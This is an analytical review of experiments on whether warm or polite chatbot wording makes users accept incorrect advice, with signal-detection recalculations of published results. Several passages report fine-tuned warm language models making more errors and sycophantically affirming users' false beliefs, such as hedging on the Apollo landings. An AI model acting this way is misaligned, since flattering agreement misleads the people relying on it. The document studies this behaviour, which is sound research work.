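# Whether warm phrasing makes users accept incorrect AI advice

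## What is being asked, and how acceptance of wrong advice is measured

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decide how the assistants sound, and many have chosen a friendly tone, with greetings, words of sympathy and offers of further help. A friendly tone is no evidence that an answer is correct, but it might affect what people do with the answer. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have begun to test whether people accept wrong advice more often when it is phrased warmly. There are few such experiments, and their results conflict.

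Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether coughing helps during a heart attack. A neutral reply might be, "Yes. Coughing hard during a heart attack keeps the blood flowing until help arrives." A warm reply might be, "What a thoughtful thing to ask! Yes. Coughing hard during a heart attack keeps the blood flowing until help arrives. I'm always here if anything else is worrying you." Both replies make the same false claim, a known hoax, in the same words. The replies are invented, but the error is realistic. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a project page for research on friendly chatbots, quotes a warmer model's reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief". If a hundred people read the neutral reply and another hundred read the warm one, in which group would more people accept the claim?

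### Tone, trust and reliance

Warmth is the friendliness and goodwill that a message conveys. In the example, it comes from the opening compliment and the closing offer; elsewhere it may come from emotional words or emojis. A politeness marker is narrower, a word or phrase that softens a possible slight to the listener, such as "with respect". A message can be polite but cold. Confidence wording expresses how sure the system is, from "I'm certain" to "I'm not sure, but". Real chatbots tend to mix all three, which makes their effects hard to separate. If an experiment makes a reply both friendlier and more confident, researchers cannot tell which change affected the reader.

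Trust and reliance are also easily confused. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice, switching to it from an earlier answer, or acting on it without checking. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and they argue that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people relied on the right advice. They say a person may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice, or may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

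Warmth gives a further reason to keep trust ratings separate from acceptance of advice. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent, "signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability". The definition comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge others largely by whether they mean well and whether they are able. Under this definition, higher trust ratings for a warm chatbot are close to a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed the difference the experimenters meant to create. The ratings would show that the chatbot came across as warm, but not whether anyone believed what it said about the coughing.

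### How often the answer is wrong, and how often people accept it

A warm tone could lead to more accepted errors in two quite different ways. The system might produce more errors, or people might accept a larger share of the errors it produces. The two combine by multiplication:

P(user accepts a wrong answer) = P(answer is wrong) × P(accept, given wrong)

The term on the left is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. Researchers can measure the error rate, P(answer is wrong), by testing the model without users, but measuring the acceptance rate, P(accept, given wrong), requires an experiment with people.

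The best-known evidence on warmth concerns how often models give wrong answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close and supportive friend. They told it to keep the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o), which means they trained the finished models a little further, on the rewritten conversations. Each warm model and its original answered the same questions, which covered general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy claims and medical exam problems. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

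After adjustment for model and task, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the smallest rise on trivia (4.9 points) and the largest on medical questions (8.6). Their abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with that average and probably describes the worse cases. An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports rises on plain questions from 0.25 points for Llama-8b to 15.1 for Mistral-Small. Only Qwen-32b came near 30, and only when the user both sounded sad and stated a false belief. An Oxford Internet Institute press release (2026) gives the same range as "10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which confuses percentage points with relative change, since the average relative rise was about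 60%. The average of about 7.4 points is the better figure to use.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what the user believes whether or not it is true. They added lines such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such false beliefs. In the preprint's regression, warm models made 11.0 percentage points more errors than the originals when the user stated a false belief and 7.6 points more on the same questions without one, so only about 3.4 points of the gap come from the stated belief. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

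Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers ran controls to test whether warmth caused the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points. For the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the damage, the cold models should have made more errors too.

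Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this reading. They rebuilt the training set at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that the Oxford study lacked by training models on the original replies with no change of tone. These models got worse too. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points on the misconceptions test whether it was trained on the unaltered replies or the warm ones. Across the three models and four tests that the two studies share, the warm version did as well as or better than the unaltered version in eight of twelve comparisons, and did worse by 1 to 4 points in the other four. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, a mismatch between long chat transcripts and short factual questions.

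The two findings conflict less than they seem to. All of the models that Shi and colleagues trained have about 8 billion parameters, and none of the Oxford cold controls was that small. Small models may be easier to damage, and the drop in Llama-8b's general knowledge fits that explanation. For the larger models, the cold controls are still decent evidence that warmth did some of the harm, though Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth. The effect was also weaker and less consistent when Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed models to be warm, without training them. In their preprint's per-model results, Llama-70b with a warm instruction was 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions.

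The five Oxford models are old by now, so the 7.4-point figure can't be assumed to hold for current ones. *FIGS* (2026), which tested sycophancy over several turns of conversation, found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, whereas the Oxford tests looked only at single replies. The link between personality and sycophancy is less consistent. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases, but in most models, playing any character often lowered sycophancy compared with playing none.

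None of these studies measured whether users accept the errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher scored what the models wrote, and no participant had to decide whether to believe it. Showing people the warm and original answers from their study would not settle the matter, because the answers differ in substance. In the Oxford Internet Institute's examples, when asked whether the Apollo landings were real, the original model confirmed that they were and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model replied that there are "lots of differing opinions". If the warm answer left readers with more doubts about Apollo, its content would be enough to explain them. To isolate the effect of tone on acceptance, an experimenter has to keep the answers the same and change only the wording around them, as in the coughing example. The later experiments do this, or at least try to.

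An invented case shows how the two rates combine. Say a neutral chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept half of its wrong answers. Then 10% of all its answers are accepted errors. Now say a warm version is wrong 27.4% of the time, borrowing the Oxford average, and users accept 55% of its wrong answers. Accepted errors rise to 0.274 × 0.55, or about 15.1% of all answers. The rise of 5.1 points breaks down as follows:

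| Change | Calculation | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| More errors, same acceptance | 7.4% × 50% | 3.7 |
| Same errors, more acceptance | 20% × 5% | 1.0 |
| Both at once: extra acceptance of the extra errors | 7.4% × 5% | 0.4 |

With these numbers, most of the harm comes from the model being wrong more often. For a change in acceptance alone to add 3.7 points, users would have to go from accepting 50% of errors to accepting 68.5%. Other figures could easily give the opposite result. If a company made its chatbot warm without any loss of accuracy, any added harm would come from users accepting a larger share of its errors. The size of that harm also depends on the starting error rate. If the chatbot were wrong 2% of the time, the same 5-point rise in acceptance would add 0.1 points.

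If warm training makes a model more inclined to affirm false beliefs that users already hold, more of its errors will be ones that users are ready to accept. The acceptance rate for a real warm chatbot could then rise even if tone had no effect on readers. An experiment with fixed answers deliberately excludes this and measures only the effect of the wording, which may be smaller than the chatbot's overall effect on acceptance.

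### Counting acceptance

In most of the relevant experiments, people answer a series of questions with advice from a system, some of it right and some of it wrong, and researchers record their answers. The crudest measure is agreement, the share of trials in which the person's final answer matches the system's. Because agreement counts matches with both right and wrong advice, it helps to separate the two kinds of trial. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

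Studies define acceptance of wrong advice differently. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered alone before seeing the advice, which lets researchers count only the people whose answers the advice changed. The review's formula for overreliance takes the decisions on which the person and the system first disagreed and calculates the share in which the person switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Without a first answer, someone who already believed the coughing myth counts as having accepted wrong advice, although the chatbot changed nothing. When a study compares tones, random assignment largely solves this problem, because each group will include about as many such people. But overreliance figures of 50% in one study and 20% in another may reflect little more than different ways of counting.

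If overreliance goes up with a warm tone, people may have become readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, or they may have become worse at noticing which answers are wrong. Signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods for describing how well an observer tells signal from noise, separates these two explanations.

The idea is that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the reader. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. The reader accepts any advice whose plausibility exceeds a personal cutoff. If plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong, the two acceptance rates are enough to calculate the distance between the curves and the position of the cutoff. The calculation uses z, which converts a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell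 curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84, and z(20%) is about −0.84.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the curves:

d′ = z(accept right) − z(accept wrong)

A reader with a d′ of zero accepts wrong advice exactly as often as right advice. Higher values mean better discrimination. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff:

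c = −½[z(accept right) + z(accept wrong)]

At c = 0, the reader rejects right advice as often as they accept wrong advice. A negative c means the reader has a lenient criterion and leans towards accepting advice. A more lenient criterion raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice without changing d′.

Three hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a user reads advice in a neutral tone and accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The other two show different ways the same user might respond to a warm tone.

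| | Neutral tone | Warm tone, more lenient | Warm tone, worse at telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80% | 88% | 74% |
| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 20% | 12% | 26% |
| Agreement, if half the advice is right | 65% | 75.5% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.42 | −0.75 | −0.45 |

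For the neutral user, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. The lenient user accepts 13 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 8 points more of the right advice. These increases are equal when converted to z-scores, so d′ stays the same and only c changes. This user detects errors as well as before but accepts advice more readily. The user in the last column accepts 10 points more of the wrong advice and 6 points less of the right advice, so d′ falls by more than half while c barely changes. Overreliance rises for both users, but only the last has become worse at detecting errors.

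Whether the lenient user is worse off depends on how often the advice is right. The figures here assume questions with two possible answers, so a user who rejects wrong advice ends up correct. If half the advice is right, the neutral user gets 65% of the questions correct and the lenient user 62.5%. If 80% of it is right, the neutral user gets 74% and the lenient user about 78%. The two do equally well when the system is right about 62% of the time. Above that, the lenient user gets more questions correct despite accepting more wrong advice. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be unreasonable for advice about a heart attack. The user with the lower d′ does worse than the neutral user at any level of system accuracy.

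The remedies would probably differ as well. A general warning to be sceptical of chatbots might push the lenient user's criterion back up, though that user would then also reject some good advice. The warning would do little for someone who can no longer tell which answers to doubt. That person needs to check the advice against another source before deciding.

A study that reports only agreement would show the neutral user and the last user as almost identical, at 65% and 67%, and would miss a 10-point rise in overreliance. A study in which every piece of advice is wrong can measure overreliance but not d′ or c, and the two warm-tone users, at 63% and 60%, would look much the same. Even with both correct and incorrect advice, the estimates can be unreliable if each person sees only a few wrong answers. Many people will then accept all or none of them, and because z has no finite value at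 0% or 100%, researchers have to adjust the rates or pool people together before they can compute d′ and c.

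## Polite and rude automation in flight-simulator tasks

Later politeness studies build on Parasuraman and Miller's *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004), which tested an engine-warning aid in a flight simulator. Later papers repeat its finding that a polite aid that was right 60% of the time served users about as well as a rude one that was right 80% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that politeness leads people to overlook errors, partly because "polite" meant something other than a friendly tone, and partly because the results don't separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong.

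### What counted as good manners

Parasuraman and Miller use the word "etiquette" broadly, for any behaviour that people expect of one another and read intentions into. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its GPS antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to a mode that no longer corrected for wind and tide, but the display gave no obvious sign of the change, and the officers kept steering by it. Parasuraman and Miller see this as a breach of etiquette, because a crew would expect a human navigator to report a lost signal. The officers relied too much on the display, but a friendlier tone would not have helped them.

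Sixteen participants, some of them general aviation pilots, steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick and managed its fuel by hand while a computer aid monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it displayed a text message about which readings to check. A typical message included a warning that the engine pressure ratio was nearing the yellow zone, a request to cross-check the exhaust temperature, and a mention of a possible flame-out, in which the engine stops burning fuel. The aid gave correct advice on 6 of 10 malfunctions in the low-reliability condition and 8 of 10 in the high-reliability condition.

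The polite aid gave a five-second warning before it offered advice. It stayed silent if the user was already making the right check, and it waited for the user to finish one query before starting the next. The rude aid gave no warning, interrupted users who were already checking the engine, and urged them to start the next query before they had finished the current one. Etiquette here therefore meant timing, mainly interruption and impatience, rather than warmth. Parasuraman and Miller describe no greetings, compliments or apologies in the polite version and no insults in the rude one. Their sample message includes a "please", but they do not present it as part of the difference. In interviews afterwards, participants complained about the rude aid's interruptions, so they had noticed the intended difference.

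Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable (p < 0.01). They also did better when it was polite (p < 0.05), at both levels of reliability. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Participants did best with the aid that was both polite and reliable. They did slightly worse with the polite 60% aid than with the rude 80% aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two aids worked equally well. Parasuraman and Miller call their findings preliminary.

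Parasuraman and Miller also considered whether any interruption, rude or not, would have hurt performance. Four more participants received general reminders, such as not to forget the engine readings, that were either considerately timed or intrusive. The intrusive reminders had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust, and Parasuraman and Miller take this as a sign that rudeness, rather than interruption as such, mattered in the main experiment. Four people are far too few to rule out an effect. General reminders are also easier to ignore than a message about the check the user is making, as Parasuraman and Miller acknowledge.

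### Better diagnosis without a count of accepted errors

The main measure was the percentage of faults that participants diagnosed correctly. This mixes two kinds of trial. If the aid is right on a share r of the faults, then

P(correct) = r × P(correct, given right advice) + (1 − r) × P(correct, given wrong advice)

The same improvement in total accuracy can come from either term. The invented figures below show three ways a polite aid could raise accuracy from 58% to 66% at the lower reliability.

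| | Correct when advice is right | Correct when advice is wrong | Total, 60% reliable | Total, 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude aid | 70% | 40% | 58% | 64% |
| Polite aid: users follow more advice | 90% | 30% | 66% | 78% |
| Polite aid: users catch more errors | 70% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| Polite aid: users diagnose better in general | 78% | 48% | 66% | 72% |

In the second row, politeness makes users more likely to be misled, even though they get more diagnoses right. In the third row, it makes them better at catching the aid's mistakes. A researcher who saw only the 60% column could not distinguish these two cases. The last row may be the most natural interpretation of the 2004 result, since an aid that doesn't interrupt leaves a busy person more time to read the gauges.

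Comparing the two reliability levels could help explain why politeness was beneficial. Its benefit should be larger with the better aid if it made people follow more advice (14 points in the table, against 8), and smaller if it made them catch more errors (4 points). Parasuraman and Miller found a benefit at both levels, which is compatible with all three rows, but their sample was too small to usefully compare the sizes. The higher trust ratings don't settle the question either, because users might well prefer an aid that lets them finish what they are doing, whether or not they believe it more.

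### Polite wording from a computer tutor

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) lists several follow-up studies that did not consistently reproduce the benefit of etiquette for trust. One, *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence* (Spain and Madhavan, 2009), studied etiquette alongside pedigree, roughly a system's credentials. Another, *Affect-Aware Adaptive Tutoring Based on Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies* (Yang and Dorneich, 2018), changed the style of a computer tutor's feedback.

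The tutoring work comes much closer to studying tone than the simulator work did. It uses four styles from a linguistic theory of politeness. A bald request is direct, as in "Pass the salt." Positive politeness adds a compliment or a sign of familiarity, so it is the closest of the four to warmth. Negative politeness acknowledges the imposition, as in "I was wondering if..." An off-record remark only hints at what the speaker wants.

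*Evaluating Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies to Mitigate User Frustration and Improve Learning* (2018) describes a related experiment in which 40 university students each worked through 20 mathematics problems from a practice book for a graduate admissions exam. Between 30 and 40% of past test-takers had solved each problem. An automated tutor gave feedback in one of the four styles or gave none. To frustrate the students on some problems, the researchers set a time limit and labelled hard problems as easy. Motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance all varied with the style of feedback, and the most effective style depended on whether the student was frustrated. Yang and Dorneich then built a tutor that chose its style by rules drawn from such results. It improved the same four outcomes more than a tutor that chose at random.

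So wording alone can affect how well people work with a computer, and there may be no single best style for everyone. However, the experiment with 40 students varied frustration and etiquette, not whether the feedback was correct. We therefore can't tell whether a student who solved more problems after encouraging, accurate feedback would also have followed a wrong hint or would have noticed the mistake.

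### Higher scores after rude feedback

A larger experiment found the opposite of the 2004 result in some conditions. For a master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) analysed data from 204 undergraduates who did an online matching task. Half played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to pair the closest taxi and customer on a map. The other half did the same task as a battlefield commander, pairing friendly units with enemy ones, a setting meant to make mistakes seem more serious.

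Guyton also varied how much of the work the computer did. Human-factors researchers divide automation into four stages: the system filters information (stage 1), combines it into a picture of the situation (stage 2), recommends a decision (stage 3), and carries it out (stage 4). In Guyton's stage 2 blocks, the aid listed the possible pairs and their distances in random order. In the stage 3 blocks, it ranked them from best to worst, so participants could take the top one. Each participant did four blocks of 50 trials, one block for each combination of stage (2 or 3) and reliability (60% or 80%).

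Pak and colleagues class the 2004 engine aid as stage 2. That seems roughly right, although the aid also told users which readings to check, which is a kind of recommendation.

The study varied the politeness of the feedback after each answer, not of the advice. Polite feedback praised a correct answer ("great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up") and apologised for an incorrect one. Rude feedback only confirmed a correct answer, and it blamed the participant for a mistake ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare"). It also showed mistakes in red with exclamation marks, while the polite version showed successes in green. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from colour or bluntness as well as courtesy. The study also compared courtesy with outright blame, whereas a company deciding how its chatbot should sound is more likely to choose between a warm tone and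 a neutral one.

In the taxi task, participants given rude feedback found the best pair in 68.9% of trials, against 64.3% for those given polite feedback. In the battlefield task, the two groups scored about the same (65.3% and 65.6%). The rude-feedback group did better when the aid ranked the pairs (73.6% against 71.1%), but the difference was not significant when the aid only listed them. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (Guyton, Pak and Rovira, 2024), which appears to report the same experiment, also concludes that etiquette mattered more at stage 3.

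The evidence for a difference between stages is weaker than this suggests. A significant result at only one stage does not show that the stages differ, and Guyton lists no significant interaction between etiquette and stage in the overall analysis of accuracy. A very rough calculation from the group averages in the thesis gives a gap of 1.7 points at stage 2, not far from the 2.5 points at stage 3. Guyton also seems to have treated each participant's blocks as if they came from different people, since the tests of etiquette have about 820 degrees of freedom with only 204 participants, and this would make the p-values too small. The finding that rude feedback raised scores is therefore tentative, especially the finding that it did so only at stage 3.

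### Why rudeness might have helped

Guyton and colleagues propose that rude feedback lowers people's confidence in their own ability, makes them feel they need the aid because the task seems more demanding, and makes them pay more attention by raising their arousal. The thesis measured confidence and perceived demand with questionnaires but did not measure arousal.

Participants rated how confident they were that they could do the task without the aid, on a scale from 10 to 100. The average was 62.8 after rude feedback and 66.7 after polite feedback. They also rated how much they relied on the aid, and at stage 3 this rating was higher in the rude-feedback group (59.8) than in the polite-feedback group (53.0). Both differences fit the idea that people who doubt themselves rely more on the aid, but the reliance ratings are self-reported and don't record what participants did. The thesis adds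 both ratings into a single trust score, although the polite-feedback group was higher on confidence and the rude-feedback group was higher on reliance. Total trust was almost identical in the two groups.

Workload explains the accuracy difference less well. On a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, the rude-feedback group scored 369 and the polite-feedback group 352. The significant difference was in the battlefield task, where etiquette had no effect on accuracy. In the taxi task, etiquette affected accuracy but had no significant effect on workload. If extra workload had improved accuracy by making people rely more on the aid, both effects should have appeared in the same task.

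Guyton's arousal explanation relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. The closest evidence on arousal comes from three questions about how important the task was, how serious poor performance would be and how much pressure participants felt. The rude-feedback group averaged 14.9 out of 21 and the polite-feedback group 13.1, but answers to the three questions did not agree closely. A second task, in which participants had to respond whenever the name "Warren" appeared, might have shown who was more alert, but Guyton left 156 of the 204 participants out of that analysis because they did so badly at it.

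Self-doubt and alertness also lead to opposite predictions about wrong advice. People who doubt themselves should adopt a more lenient criterion and follow more of the aid's suggestions, good and bad, while people who are more alert should have higher sensitivity and catch more of the bad ones. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* reports the improvement in the blocks where the aid ranked the pairs and was 80% reliable. Always taking the top pair in those blocks would have scored 80%, so anyone scoring below that could have gained by following the aid more often. If self-doubt led people to do so, rude feedback increased overreliance even as it raised scores. Confirming this would require separate accuracy figures for the trials on which the aid was wrong, which neither the thesis nor the paper's abstract gives. Pak and colleagues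 made this possibility the starting point for their experiment with a polite chatbot.

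## A polite quiz assistant whose errors were caught more often

If curt automation makes people doubt themselves and rely on it more, courteous automation should make them rely on it less and accept fewer of its mistakes. Pak and colleagues tested this idea in a 2024 paper in *Ergonomics*, using a simulated chatbot that helped students with a hard quiz. Students accepted fewer of the chatbot's errors when its answers contained politeness markers. The difference was larger than the paper's summary suggests, but judging from the paper's sample answers, something other than politeness could have caused it.

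The 196 participants were students aged 18 to 23, 71 of them at Clemson University and 125 at the US Military Academy at West Point. The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral chatbot, a polite chatbot or no chatbot. The quiz had 30 four-option questions on subjects such as physics, history and psychology. The researchers had eight students rate 45 candidate questions for difficulty and kept the 30 rated hardest.

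The researchers told students in the chatbot groups that they were testing the usability of a new system and should aim for a high grade. For each question, students rated their own knowledge of the topic, then clicked a button to ask the chatbot. A prewritten answer appeared one word at a time to look like a live reply. Students rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of the answer and their trust in the chatbot before choosing an option. The screen then showed for a second and a half whether their choice was correct.

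The chatbot gave right answers to 21 questions and wrong answers to 9, which the software picked at random. One option always matched the false claim, so a student who chose it had accepted the error. People don't usually grade a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so grading 30 of them may have made both groups more critical.

### How often students chose the false option

| | No chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
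|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 76 | 68 | 52 |
| Quiz answers correct | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| Followed a right answer, as reported | – | 64% | 62% |
| Followed a wrong answer, as reported | – | 25% | 20% |
| Trust in the chatbot (10-point scale) | – | 6.03 | 5.69 |
| Own knowledge of the topic | 1.90 | 2.65 | 2.73 |
| Mental demand of the task | 4.24 | 3.75 | 4.71 |

The polite group followed wrong answers significantly less often than the neutral group (p < 0.001), while the difference for right answers was not significant. However, the percentages for both kinds of answer can't be what they appear to be. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a guide that Pak and colleagues cite, divides the number of right items accepted by the total number of right items, and does the same for wrong items. Here that would mean dividing by 21 for right answers and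 by 9 for wrong ones.

The quiz scores rule this out. If the polite group followed the chatbot on 62% of the 21 questions it answered correctly, they got 13.0 of those questions right. They got 69% of all 30 questions right, or 20.7, so they would have needed another 7.7 from the 9 questions the chatbot got wrong. But if they chose the false option on 20% of those 9, they could have got at most 7.2 right, and rounding can't account for the difference.

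The percentages make sense if both are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, the neutral group chose the false option on an average of 7.5 of the 9 questions (83%), and the polite group on 6.0 (67%). Pak and colleagues do not report these two figures, which follow from their averages. Changing the divisor does not affect the significance test, because it rescales every student's count by the same factor. Based on the reported spread, the difference is roughly 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large.

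Overreliance was very high in both groups, though an average student with the polite chatbot avoided one or two more of the nine errors than one in the other group. Some students might have chosen the chatbot's wrong answer without any advice, but the paper doesn't report how often the group without a chatbot did so. If that group's wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen that answer about 20% of the time.

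The polite group avoided 1.5 more of the chatbot's errors but scored only about 0.3 questions higher on the quiz. After rejecting a wrong answer, students still had to find the right one among the other three options, so the 1.5 extra rejections led to only about 0.9 more correct answers. The polite group also followed 0.6 fewer of the chatbot's right answers. A student who accepted every answer from the chatbot would have scored 70%, slightly above the average in either group.

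The reported 25% and 20% are still useful as the shares of all answers that were both wrong and accepted. However, they depend on the chatbot's error rate, which Pak and colleagues set at 30% to fall within published estimates for chatbots of the time. They prepared the answers in December 2023 and January 2024.

Trust ratings did not reflect the difference in behaviour. The polite chatbot's average was slightly lower, but not significantly, and ratings of its expertise and answer quality were also similar. Trust also differed between campuses without a significant difference in reliance. West Point students trusted the chatbot about 0.8 points less than Clemson students and rated its answers lower (6.02 against 6.80), but the campuses did not differ significantly in quiz scores or in the paper's measures of sensitivity and caution. The effect of politeness did not depend on campus either.

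### More cautious or better at spotting errors

In their signal detection analysis, Pak and colleagues count a correct chatbot answer as the signal, and choosing the chatbot's option as reporting a signal. A "more conservative" student accepts fewer of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong.

The paper concludes that politeness made students both more conservative and more sensitive. It prints no values for d′ or c. Because the scores did not follow a bell curve, Pak and colleagues used two substitutes that do not require one. With H for the share of right answers accepted and F for the share of wrong answers accepted, the usual formulas are:

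A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A′ measures sensitivity and normally runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). B″ measures bias and runs from −1 (extreme readiness to accept) to +1 (extreme caution). A′ was 0.79 in the neutral group and 0.80 in the polite group, while B″ was 0.10 in the neutral group and 0.20 in the polite group. Both differences were statistically significant, though Pak and colleagues call the effects modest. The statistical models, which also included campus, explained 8% of the variation in A′ and 12% in B″.

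Both measures seem to have the same problem as the percentages. Putting the reported 64% and 25% into the formulas gives an A′ of 0.78 and a B″ of 0.10 for the neutral group, and 62% and 20% give 0.80 and 0.19 for the polite group, almost exactly the published averages. A student who accepted all 30 answers without thinking would have an H of 70% and an F of 30% as shares of the whole quiz, which gives an A′ of 0.79 and a B″ of 0. That student would catch no errors, yet would appear as discerning as the neutral group's average and show no bias towards accepting advice.

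Dividing by 21 and 9 instead changes the picture:

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 91% | 89% |
| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.17 | −0.82 |
| A′, published | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A′, recalculated | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B″, published | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B″, recalculated | −0.28 | −0.37 |

These values are rough because they come from rounded group averages rather than each student's answers. They still suggest a larger gain in sensitivity than the paper reports, and a lenient criterion in both groups. The claim that politeness made students more cautious becomes less certain. The rise in c from −1.17 to −0.82 supports it, but B″ moves slightly the other way. B″ also changes when sensitivity does, so c is probably the better guide.

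The gain in sensitivity could be partly an artefact. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two groups were equally sensitive and differed only in how readily they said yes. A′ and d′ often showed a difference in sensitivity anyway, in part because real data may not fit the measures' assumptions. The quiz was not a memory test, but Levi and colleagues expect the problem to affect other tasks where people judge one item at a time.

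A change in caution alone probably doesn't explain this result. With d′ fixed at 0.40, a shift in criterion large enough to cut acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 67% would also have cut acceptance of right answers from 91% to about 80%, but it fell only to 89%. Caution alone could produce that pattern only if right answers varied far more in plausibility than wrong ones. The students with the polite chatbot probably got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the part of the result that Pak and colleagues had not predicted.

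### Whether neutral wording slights the user

The prediction came from the same linguistic theory of politeness as the computer tutor's four styles. In this theory, a remark threatens a person's face, or social image, if it treats them as ignorant or unintelligent. Even a plain statement can do this mildly unless the speaker softens it. Pak and colleagues reason that an ordinary chatbot answer, which has no such softening, may seem slightly rude. This would lower the user's confidence and increase reliance, as rude feedback was expected to do, and politeness markers would prevent it.

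Little direct evidence supports any of these steps. Pak and colleagues report no manipulation check with the students, so it is unknown whether any of them found the neutral answers rude or the polite ones polite. Students' ratings of their own knowledge, the closest thing to a measure of confidence, were almost the same in the two chatbot groups. The ratings came before each answer, so they could reflect a lasting loss of confidence from earlier questions but not a momentary one.

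Both chatbot groups also rated their knowledge higher than the students without a chatbot did. Pak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that having an AI assistant inflates people's view of what they know. Another possible explanation is that feedback lowered the ratings of students working alone, who got most questions wrong and were told so each time.

The workload results count against the original explanation. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance* reported higher workload after rude feedback, but in the quiz the polite group found the task more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues suggest that polite wording drew more attention to the answers, and that this helped students notice errors.

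This explanation would fit the gain in sensitivity better than self-doubt does, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared five workload scales, and the groups differed significantly only on mental demand (p < 0.05). The difference in reported effort did not reach significance. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a student who doubts the chatbot's answer has to work out the question alone, which is more demanding than clicking the option it suggests.

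Pak and colleagues suggest that students used to plain chatbot prose might have read the polite answers more closely because they were unusual. If so, the effect should fade as students get used to them. But the researchers think two politeness markers per answer are too few to seem very novel. Comparing early and late quiz questions would partly test whether novelty explains the effect.

A theory of automation may not apply to chatbots. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that the classic findings on automation come from trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks. They consider it an open question whether the same effects hold for untrained people who ask a chatbot about anything they like.

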